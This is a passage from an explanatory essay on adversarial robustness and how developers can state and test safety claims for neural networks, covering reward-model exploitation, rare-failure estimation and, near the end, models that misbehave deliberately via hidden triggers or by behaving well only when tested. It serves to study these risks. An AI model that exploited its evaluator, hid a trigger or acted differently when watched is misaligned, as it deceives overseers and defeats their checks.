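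Small changes are also easy to score, because each altered picture keeps the original's label and a computer can check millions of them without a person labeling each one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the ball of small changes as a toy problem for this reason and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions came from training directly on the toy problem and did not carry over.

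The scoring was also unreliable, because it depends on how well an attack searches the ball. By 2018, stronger attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported. One warning sign is a defence that does better against a more powerful attacker, such as one who has the weights, than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the stronger attack was badly run. A proof over the ball avoids this problem, but only for networks that verifiers can handle.

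Other researchers study small changes for reasons unrelated to security. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a cat that a model classifies as guacamole. He grants that nobody is going to carry out this attack, but he thinks the picture reveals something fundamental about all machine learning models. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that if a classifier labels many obvious non-birds as birds, its developers have not taught it what a bird is, and they should want to know that even if they expect no attacks. Gilmer and colleagues accept this kind of motive but object to papers that claim to improve security without naming an attacker.

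Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' view that a classifier that errs on a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. He argued in the paper that volume is mostly irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method computes one altered picture from each original, and together these altered pictures fill no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify them. In his view, security depends on how easily attackers can find an error, whether it also works on other models and whether they can repeat it. His argument is the stronger one. It also means that accuracy on ordinary test pictures is a poor measure of security, although lower accuracy does make the test set attack easier.

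For attackers who must preserve content, Gilmer and colleagues suggest training on some kinds of alteration, such as rotation and added lines, and testing on kinds left out of training. This measures whether a defence works against something new, though it proves nothing about the full set of alterations such an attacker could make. They also suggest defences outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant could signal every time it receives a command. The developer could then claim that no command goes through without a signal, even if the speech recogniser gets some sounds wrong.

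### Who moves first

Instead of defining the set by what attackers can do, an engineer might prefer to define it by what they have done, since she can collect examples of that. Whether this works depends on who has to commit first, the engineer to a set or the attacker to an input.

Suppose a face scanner can learn to detect masks or wigs, but not both. If the intruders must decide how often to wear each disguise before the operator trains the scanner, their best plan is to wear each half the time. The operator trains the scanner to detect one, and half the intruders get through. If the operator has to train the scanner first and the intruders find out what it detects, they all wear the other disguise and they all get through.

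In general, let E(f, D) be the error rate of model f on inputs from a distribution D, a rule that gives each possible input its probability. Then

max over D of [min over f of E(f, D)] ≤ min over f of [max over D of E(f, D)].

The attacker commits first on the left side, which is 0.5 in the example, and the defender commits first on the right side, which is 1. A scanner that could detect both disguises would bring both sides down to 0, so the order matters less as the model becomes able to handle all the attacks at once.

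Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train on them, or train a detector to recognise them. Early detectors of adversarial pictures did well in this setting. Once the attacker can take the detector into account, her inputs depend on it, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors exploited this, and Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have helped the field avoid the episode. KataGo's developers had the same problem when they trained it against the ring attack and a retrained adversary got around that defence.

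Past attacks can therefore define X only if the attacker can't respond. But they can show that a proposed set is too small, because the set should include every input an attacker has already used.

Learning from past attacks is still worthwhile when each new attack does limited damage and the defender can respond. Spammers used to misspell words that filters associate with spam, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a filter that resisted this trick. It still made errors, but it stopped an attack that spammers were using. A missed spam message is only a nuisance, whereas a defender may have no chance to respond after a disastrous failure.

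Restricting what the attacker can observe restores some of the defender's advantage. For example, a social media site might ban an account after its first forbidden picture, which leaves the attacker little room for trial and error. Such restrictions make the filter's failures harder to find but don't remove them.

### Optimisation as the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The law can apply without an attacker. For example, developers often train a network on human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an answer or a plan, then use its scores to choose plans or train another system. Such an evaluator is also called a reward model when its scores are used for training.

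Suppose a program draws plans at random, an evaluator scores them and the program carries out the one with the highest score. The evaluator is right about all plans except one in a million. Those rare plans are harmful, but they score higher than any good plan. If the program compares n plans, it chooses a harmful one with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

This probability is 0.1% for a thousand plans and 99.995% for ten million, even though the evaluator is equally accurate in both cases and no one intends harm. We can learn little about the plans a large search will select from a claim about the plans people ordinarily propose, so the evaluator's input set has to contain every plan the search can reach.

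*Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this argument about evaluators that are right "virtually all of the time on natural inputs", and it recounts an experiment in which sampling missed errors. Gilmer and others made two classes of artificial data, points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, in a space of many dimensions. A network trained on a million points made no errors on ten million random ones. Its boundary between the classes should have been a sphere in the gap, but it was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Some points on the two spheres were therefore misclassified, and a search could find them.

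*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 FAR.AI essay, applies the argument to training. Many proposals for making an advanced AI system safe use a second network to judge the first. If the judge's scores are the training signal, training rewards the main system for whatever the judge overrates. The main system doesn't need to be clever or intend anything, because gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights step by step, can do the searching. The essay points out that reward models for language models gave high scores to gibberish. In another case, a training process that relied on human feedback produced a robot that only appeared to grasp an object. Such a search may need little training. In the Go attack, an adversary that began with random play was beating KataGo decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, or 6% for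 a version that KataGo's developers had hardened.

The essay rates the danger by how strongly each method rewards exploitation. Training on a learned reward model gets a rating of "high". Imitating human demonstrations gets "low-medium", because the system only has to match the examples. Tools that check a finished system also get "low-medium", since their verdicts don't feed back into training. In practice some feedback creeps in, because a laboratory whose expensive system fails a check will probably adjust the training and try again. (A system might also behave well during a check on purpose, which raises a separate question about triggers.)

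These ratings are the essay's guesses, and its evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, so neither shows how often current reward models fail under such pressure. The argument is also open to several objections.

Search does much less damage if the evaluator's errors are mild. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expected true value of a plan is then half its score. The best-scoring of a thousand plans scores about 4.6 on average and has a true value of about 2.3. With a million plans, those averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. A larger search therefore selects a plan with a larger error, on average, but also a higher true value. The disaster in the earlier example came from rare errors that were large and harmful, so the dispute is partly about whether learned evaluators make such errors.

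The FAR.AI essay concedes that many errors do not matter much. Its example is a reward model for a self-driving car that gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for a crash and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. The mistake would waste the passenger's time without hurting anybody. An engineer could therefore try to prove only that the reward model never scores a catastrophe above a safe outcome, without ruling out smaller errors.

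Another objection is that a system so easy to fool can't be capable enough to be dangerous. The essay partly agrees, but argues that the danger comes from the main system. A capable system that has learned to satisfy a faulty judge could do harm even if the judge is only a simple network.

Researchers also disagree about whether better training will remove the errors. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, predicted that networks would continue to have "weird squiggles", his term for odd inputs that make them fail and that a powerful search could find. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that a large enough network with enough data would probably become robust through adversarial training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cautiously favours Christiano's view because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which robust classifiers and people made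 some of the same mistakes. They trained image classifiers to resist changes of up to a total distance of 10, then searched within a distance of 30 for pictures that changed the classifiers' answers. For comparison, two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. The altered pictures also changed the answers of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same size did not.

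This is evidence that training can remove errors that people don't share, at least for small changes to photographs. The later study by Reznik and colleagues is less encouraging about larger changes, because robust models agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

A commenter on the essay raised a harder problem for evaluators of plans. Adversarial training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each result. An altered photograph can keep the label of the original, but a plan unlike any that people have considered has no similar labelled plan to take its label from. Developers could ask people to judge it, but that is slow, and the search may find plans that fool people as well.

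Developers can also limit the search by having the evaluator pick the best of N proposals from a model trained to imitate people. If the model proposes a harmful plan with probability q, the chance of ending up with a harmful one is at most Nq, however badly the evaluator errs. If q is one in a million and N is 1,000, that chance is at most 0.1%. The FAR.AI essay cites a 2022 result by Gao and colleagues that such sampling performed about as well as reinforcement learning, which trains the system to raise its score, but sampling takes too much compute when N is large. Developers also need to know q to calculate the bound, and a tiny failure rate is hard to measure.

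The essay also proposes that developers periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current judge, which has since learned from its mistakes. The judge then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly in the same way. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the previous one, the earlier judge may have been exploited.

The essay gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, a much weaker condition than the system being right on every input.

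### What the EU AI Act requires

European law has begun to require protection against adversarial inputs, though it doesn't define which inputs must be covered. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives that article of the AI Act as it stood before a 2026 amendment. The article applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts.

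Its fourth paragraph covers failures that need no attacker. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup plans are one way to achieve this. The fifth covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

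These paragraphs don't set an ε, a list of attacks or a minimum accuracy under attack. The measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider can hardly choose them without a threat model. Since detection and response count as measures, the article doesn't require a classifier to be right on every input an attacker could supply. On a plain reading, the fifth paragraph doesn't cover a developer's own training process exploiting a reward model, because no third party is involved. The fourth paragraph comes closer to covering this, since it requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

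Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect its legal terms with those of machine learning research. They hope to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), regulators will presume that a provider who follows the published standards meets the corresponding obligations under the Act. The standards' writers may therefore have more influence than the legislators over which inputs a provider must consider.

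The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted partly because the standards were late, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. The date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

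Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates will hold even if the standards are late again. A high-risk system on the market by the date that applies to it generally falls under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit-scoring model that a company releases in November 2027 and then leaves unchanged could therefore stay in use without ever having to meet Article 15.

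## Replacing "every input" with a probability

A developer who can't prove that a classifier is right on every input an attacker could supply may still be able to show that it rarely fails. This weaker claim names a distribution D of inputs and sets a limit p on the failure probability, the chance that the property P fails when the input is drawn at random from D:

Pr[P(f(x)) fails, with x drawn from D] ≤ p.

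A single counterexample doesn't refute this claim. The traffic-sign classifier may misread some pictures as long as the camera takes them rarely enough. If p is zero, the claim again covers every input that D can produce.

### What random tests can establish

Testing a sample can't prove a claim about every input, but it can support a claim about a probability. Suppose an engineer draws n pictures independently from D and the classifier gets all of them right. If the failure probability were p, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when p = 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 0.0498. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 tests. One failure among the n tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

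The calculation uses no information about the network, so it works for systems far too large for a verifier. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests. At 99.9% confidence the limit is 6.9/n, so claiming 0.0003 takes about 23,000 clean tests instead of 10,000. Lowering p can take far more, because the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/p. A claim of one failure in 10 million takes 30 million clean tests, and a person or a program has to judge every output.

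Even rare failures happen often when a system is heavily used. A system that fails once in 10 million queries will fail about 100 times in a billion. A developer with only 10,000 clean tests can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion queries. A hundred clumsy answers may be tolerable, but some failures must not happen even once. To keep the chance of a single failure in a billion queries below 1%, the failure probability per query, p, has to be below 10⁻¹¹, and showing that by testing would take about 300 billion clean tests.

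### When the inputs change

The limit p applies only to D, and a car may drive in places unlike those where its developers tested it. Suppose the new distribution D′ makes no input more than k times as likely as under D, so that D′(x) ≤ kD(x) for every x. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all failing inputs. Each term grows at most k-fold, so the failure probability under D′ is at most kp.

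Suppose 2% of the test pictures show fog, and the car then moves to a coast where 20% do. If fog looks the same in both places, k is 10 and the limit rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. The actual failure probability rises tenfold only if every failure occurs in fog, but an engineer who has seen no failures doesn't know whether they all do.

The bound also requires that D could already produce every new input. If a country introduces a stop sign that looks unlike any in the tests, D gives pictures of it a probability of zero, so no finite k exists.

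Suppose an attacker finds a failing picture x* and sends it every time. This raises its probability from D(x*) to 1, so k is at least 1/D(x*). Since x* is one of the failures, p is at least D(x*). The limit kp is therefore at least 1, so it rules out no failure rate.

The bound is still useful against the test set attack. If the attacker can try only N ordinary photographs, choosing among them makes no picture more than N times as likely to appear. With 100 photographs and p = 0.0003, her chance of success is at most 3%.

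### Correct on nearly all of a perturbation ball

A developer can also use a probability inside a perturbation ball. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a classifier to be right on most of the ball around a picture x₀ instead of all of it:

Pr[f(x₀ + δ) = the correct label] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where δ is a random change, drawn evenly from all the changes the ball allows. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier may be wrong on up to 1% of the ball.

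"Probabilistically Robust Learning" proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures that adversarial training causes, which the paper attributes to correcting a few rare points. The method applies many random changes to each training picture and adjusts the network to reduce its average error on the worst fraction ρ of the changed versions. Setting ρ to 1 amounts to training on randomly changed pictures, while values near 0 approach training on the worst case.

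They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pictures correct on at least 99% of the ball | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with projected gradient descent | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and did best on the 99% test, but an attacker could still fool the network on almost every picture. At least 87.8% of the test pictures passed the 99% test even though the attack found an error in the ball around them. The contrast was similar for handwritten digits. The new method scored 98.54% on the 99% test and 26.03% under attack, while adversarial training scored 98.34% and 94.45%.

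Robey and colleagues also proved that, for a linear classifier separating two bell-shaped clouds of data, the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows, for any ρ above zero but not for ρ = 0. The geometry suggests that the loss is small in high dimensions because the requirement ensures little protection against an attacker. Take a ball measured by total distance in 3,072 dimensions, with a flat boundary between two labels. If the boundary lies just 4.2% of the radius from the centre, 99% of the ball is still on the correct side, because a random change moves the input very little in any one direction. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary can reach it with only 4.2% of the change she is allowed.

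The premise that rare points in the ball matter less also conflicts with Goodfellow's argument that errors can be easy to find even when they fill almost no volume. Probabilistic robustness suits random disturbances, such as camera sensor noise, if the engineer knows their distribution. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, certifies the whole ball. Researchers still work on probabilistic robustness, which now has its own benchmark, *PRBench* (2025).

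### Estimating failures that nobody has found

If a failure is too rare to show up in testing, an engineer might still be able to estimate its probability from the structure of the network. The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, calls this low probability estimation. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) takes as its example an AI engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

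Pr[C(M(x)) = 1, with x drawn from D].

A catastrophe here means something that must never happen, such as the destruction of all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not count. The centre assumes that running C on every action after training would take too many resources. Even if developers had the resources, blocking an action in an emergency might itself be catastrophic.

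The centre concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a good detector. Its default plan is to use a weaker AI system that the developers trust. This system would have more time than M, and it could question M about each part of the action and run experiments to check the answers. But a much more capable M might find a harmful action that the weaker system could not recognise. Harmless actions might also set off the detector, and if they do so more often than real catastrophes, the estimate will mostly measure false alarms.

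The distribution D comes from a red team, people whose job is to make the system fail. A red team usually reports the failing inputs it finds. The centre instead treats the team's whole procedure as a distribution and asks how likely that procedure is to produce a failing input, even if it never has. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) of the centre describes a team that needs convincing newspaper articles from a future year. The team doesn't know who will be president, so it fills in the name and other details it can't know at random. Most of the resulting articles will look wrong, but a few combinations may be convincing.

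The density bound shows why the centre is interested in such tiny probabilities. Suppose the team's distribution gives every input at least a trillionth of the probability it will have in real use. Then k is a trillion, and the developer needs p to be below 10⁻¹⁸ to guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a million in real use. Confirming that p is that small would take more random tests than anyone can run.

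### Following activations through the layers

To estimate the probability without finding a failure, the centre joins M and C into one network and follows the distribution of its activations, the values its neurons take. The simplest version approximates each layer's activations with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many numbers. It starts from the inputs' mean and covariance, which records how the values vary together, and calculates the mean and covariance that the next layer would have. It then replaces that layer's true distribution with the Gaussian that matches them, and repeats these steps up to the output.

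The small network from the earlier explanation of verification, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how far off a Gaussian estimate can be. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal numbers, and count y > 6 as a failure. Each ReLU's input has a variance of 2. Its output has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of 0.68, so y has a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 1.36. A Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 6 about once in 66,000 draws. The network actually exceeds 6 about once in 740, mostly because x₁ exceeds 3 that often. The estimate is about 90 times too low because ReLU turns a symmetric distribution into one with a long upper tail, which a Gaussian can't represent. Hilton reports a similar problem in language models, where a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the values described the tails badly.

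Another version describes a layer as a sum of independent features, each with its own distribution. If C reports a catastrophe only when 20 features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Finding the right features is the difficult part, because a method that picks features to describe typical activations may leave out one that matters only in catastrophes.

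The centre considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed because it loses track of how the network computed each value. For example, a layer might pass on x together with g(x), where g is a complicated function that equals 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The next layer computes g(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. A method that can't follow g treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates the probability as one half.

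Accurately estimating such probabilities for arbitrary networks is at least NP-hard, so the centre hopes only for reasonable guesses. It illustrates such a guess with a logic puzzle that has five true-or-false variables and three conditions, each satisfied by seven eighths of all possible settings. Treating the conditions as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or 67%, but 20 of the 32 settings, or 62.5%, actually satisfy all three. For randomly chosen puzzles, this calculation is right on average. But training doesn't choose networks at random, so the centre hopes to build estimates that use the same information that training used to shape the network.

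### The experiment on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. In these tests, a "catastrophe" meant that a particular token got the highest score. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish tokens or fragments of computer code, and the token at each position was drawn independently of the others.

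For each model and distribution, the experiment ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities of output tokens, then used 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so with plain sampling the chosen token would nearly always have failed to appear.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution Q that makes the failure common and then corrects for the change:

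Pr[failure under D] = average over x drawn from Q of (D(x)/Q(x)) × [1 if x fails, otherwise 0].

If half of the inputs sampled from Q fail, and Q makes each failing input five million times as likely as D does, then each failure counts as one five-millionth and the estimated probability of failure under D is one in 10 million. Wu and Hilton's simpler version raised the probability of individual tokens that tend to increase the target's score. Their other version moved from one input to another by replacing one token at a time, using a search procedure adapted from an attack on chatbots.

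The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, needed no failing input. The better one took each sample's activations from just before the model's final scores and split them into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target, using a sorting trick to reduce the computation. The weaker method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

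Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the recombination method. The bell curve method was barely better than the best constant guess, which was used in place of plain sampling. The simpler form of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, while the token-by-token search did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

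The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the two that Wu and Hilton used, which would have widened sampling's lead. The task was also very unlike a real catastrophe, since a developer could block a single forbidden token with a filter.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding failures. They describe a program that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Extrapolation might also allow a new kind of training, in which developers adjust the model to lower the estimate. Doing this with importance sampling would amount to adversarial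 training on the failures it found.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The score was infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gave for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The score also penalized underestimates more than overestimates, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

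Parulekar and Liu built a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also proposed a new activation-based method that estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones, so that eight steps with a chance of one in ten each give 10⁻⁸. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and varies them to make new ones. When the score weighted both kinds of error about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophes may prefer that bias, but an estimate that happens to be too high for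 one token doesn't guarantee that the next token's estimate will be too.

### Rare answers and large deployments

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) holds the question fixed and estimates the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

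A user who can repeat a request is like the attacker with N photographs. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who sends it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. The results also depend heavily on the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, and each request were sampled 10,000 times, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests that never produce a harmful answer.

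To save samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Compared with Wu and Hilton's approach, it works on much larger models and on whole answers, but for less extreme probabilities.

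Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use. Angell and colleagues found they could still predict average and worst-case risk on new requests by combining estimates from many requests with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values.

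*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when such forecasts go wrong, using a method by Jones and colleagues that gives each test input a risk score and fits a line to the highest scores. For example, if one input in 1,000 scores above 5 and one in 10,000 scores above 7, each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2 points, so about one in 10 million should score above 13. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method usually predicts too much risk, which is the safer error. It can predict too little when the test set misses a separate, rare kind of failure. If one input in 100,000 belongs to that kind, 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time, but a billion queries will include about 10,000 such inputs.

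They also trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and in another, a program had to avoid hazards on a grid. Training reduced the forecasting error considerably without making the models worse at their tasks. However, the training data included the rare kind of failure, so these experiments don't show that the method would work for kinds of failure the developers had never encountered.

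### Can estimates without sampling work?

After the transformer experiment, the Alignment Research Center turned to simpler networks. In October 2025, Hilton presented a conjecture he calls the matching sampling principle. It holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. The method may need advice that points out hidden structure, such as a backdoor that nobody could find efficiently. Hilton says the centre has no formal definition of such a method. Roughly, the method must not assume that a result seen in one case will recur in others unless it identifies the reason.

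The evidence so far comes from networks with no learned structure. The centre has a method for estimating the probability that every output neuron of a single layer is active, given random normal inputs. It has also proved that the method's accuracy improves at least as fast as sampling's. Hilton thought the team was close to a method for estimating the average output of networks with several layers, but only if their weights are random. Trained networks will be much harder because the method would have to find the structure they have learned.

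David Matolcsi, who spent a year at the centre, doubts that the programme will succeed. His essay *Low Probability Estimation* imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that all three occur together is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so no analysis of the model alone can reveal it.

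By Matolcsi's account, the centre accepts this and replies that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, its weights contain that information and a good method should find it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it makes the estimates useless for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model's weights probably contain no information about how often users will accidentally set off its odd failures.

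His objection is weaker if developers only try to lower the estimate in training and don't treat it as the real probability of a catastrophe. The red team then supplies distributions that make the estimate high, and training lowers it. Matolcsi finds this idea promising and thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be useful. But he expects that a red team that doesn't know any failing input will find it very hard to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which a model might fail. Training might also lower the estimate without lowering the real probability, and some triggers, such as the factors of a particular huge number, would have almost no probability under any distribution the team could write down.

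His biggest doubt is whether good estimates are possible. One example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways, and if the model can search the web, the chance also depends on what it finds.

Matolcsi reports that the centre again replies that the estimate needs to match only what the model knows. The centre adds in its own essay that a system that sometimes causes a catastrophe deliberately would do so far more often than one that could only cause it by accident, so a rough estimate might be enough to tell them apart. Matolcsi says he never worked out what "knowing as much as the model" would mean for the accidental sentence in his example. The phrase has a clearer meaning for a model that plans to misbehave, since the model may have its own estimate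 of how likely it is to get the chance. But extracting that estimate is an older problem, which the centre calls eliciting latent knowledge, and Matolcsi doesn't see how following distributions through a network would help solve it.

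## Inputs on which a model might misbehave on purpose

A model that misbehaves deliberately might behave well in every test because its developers are watching, then misbehave once it is in use. A safety claim about such a model has to cover whatever inputs the model would treat as an opportunity to misbehave. Those inputs may look ordinary, and some may be impossible for a tester to write down.

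### Benign and malign failures

In 2018, Paul Christiano divided the failures of AI systems into two kinds. In a benign failure, a system performs badly in a situation it can't handle, such as when stickers make a classifier misread a stop sign. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but uses its abilities for a purpose its developers did not intend. The word "benign" describes only the cause of the failure. Christiano compares benign failures to security holes and grants that they could be disastrous when the stakes are high.

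He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures on every input. Malign failures seemed to him less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. This suggests a claim with a weaker property P and a very large input set X:

for every input x, the model behaves acceptably on x.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) takes its notion of acceptable behaviour from Christiano. Under this notion, honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. Christiano sets two conditions for a good definition: developers should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder.

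The objection that noise has no correct label does not apply to the weaker property, because a model that returns nonsense in response to noise has still behaved acceptably. However, acceptability can be hard to judge from the output. A coding assistant may write a program with a security flaw because it made a mistake or because it meant to leave a backdoor, and the two programs could be identical.

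Christiano admitted that the boundary between the two kinds of failure isn't always clear. For example, a slight error in a learned evaluator can lead a system that searches for high-scoring plans to competently pursue the wrong goal. He hoped the boundary would be clearer in systems designed to accept correction, but called this highly speculative.

### A trigger that nobody can write down

Christiano's best-known example is a hypothetical model that searches every input for the two prime factors of RSA-2048. It misbehaves if it finds them and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, and nobody has published its factors.

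The same trigger with a small number would be easy to find. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, and finding the factors of 8,633 takes only a short search. The factors of RSA-2048 would also be easy to check, since a computer can multiply two numbers of about 309 digits almost instantly, but no known method can find them in a feasible time. A tester who guessed numbers of the right length would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Her wrong guesses wouldn't help her make better ones, because the model behaves equally well however close she comes.

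Even a tester who understood this model perfectly could not make it misbehave. She would know that the claim "for every input, the model behaves acceptably" is false, because RSA-2048 has factors, but she could not produce a counterexample or report a violation under the rules of the verification contest. Someone may one day find the factors with a better algorithm or a powerful quantum computer and publish them. Every copy of the model that is given the news as input would then receive the trigger.

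A claim about a narrower input set, such as texts that resemble the training data, would leave this trigger out.

Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. For some conditions, nobody knows whether a suitable input exists. A model might misbehave only when given a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers would expect such a text to exist, but no one has proved it, so even someone who fully understood the model could not tell whether any input would make it misbehave.

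Triggers can also be much simpler. A model trained on web pages might misbehave only when it sees a date later than any in its training data. A tester can type a false date, but if the trigger also requires consistent news from that year, she has to invent convincing news too. Researchers have found that standard safety training can fail to remove a trigger that was trained into a model. Some language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

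Nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce a check for the factors of RSA-2048, and Christiano called the example silly. The example shows only that a search for concrete inputs can miss a trigger, no matter how well the searcher understands the model. How often real models acquire triggers this hard to produce is an empirical question.

A model could also misbehave at random, without any trigger. Hubinger considers a model that succeeds if it misbehaves at least once in use without having done so in training. Let training last n steps and use last m steps, and let the model behave well with probability p at each step. Its chance of success is

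pⁿ(1 − pᵐ),

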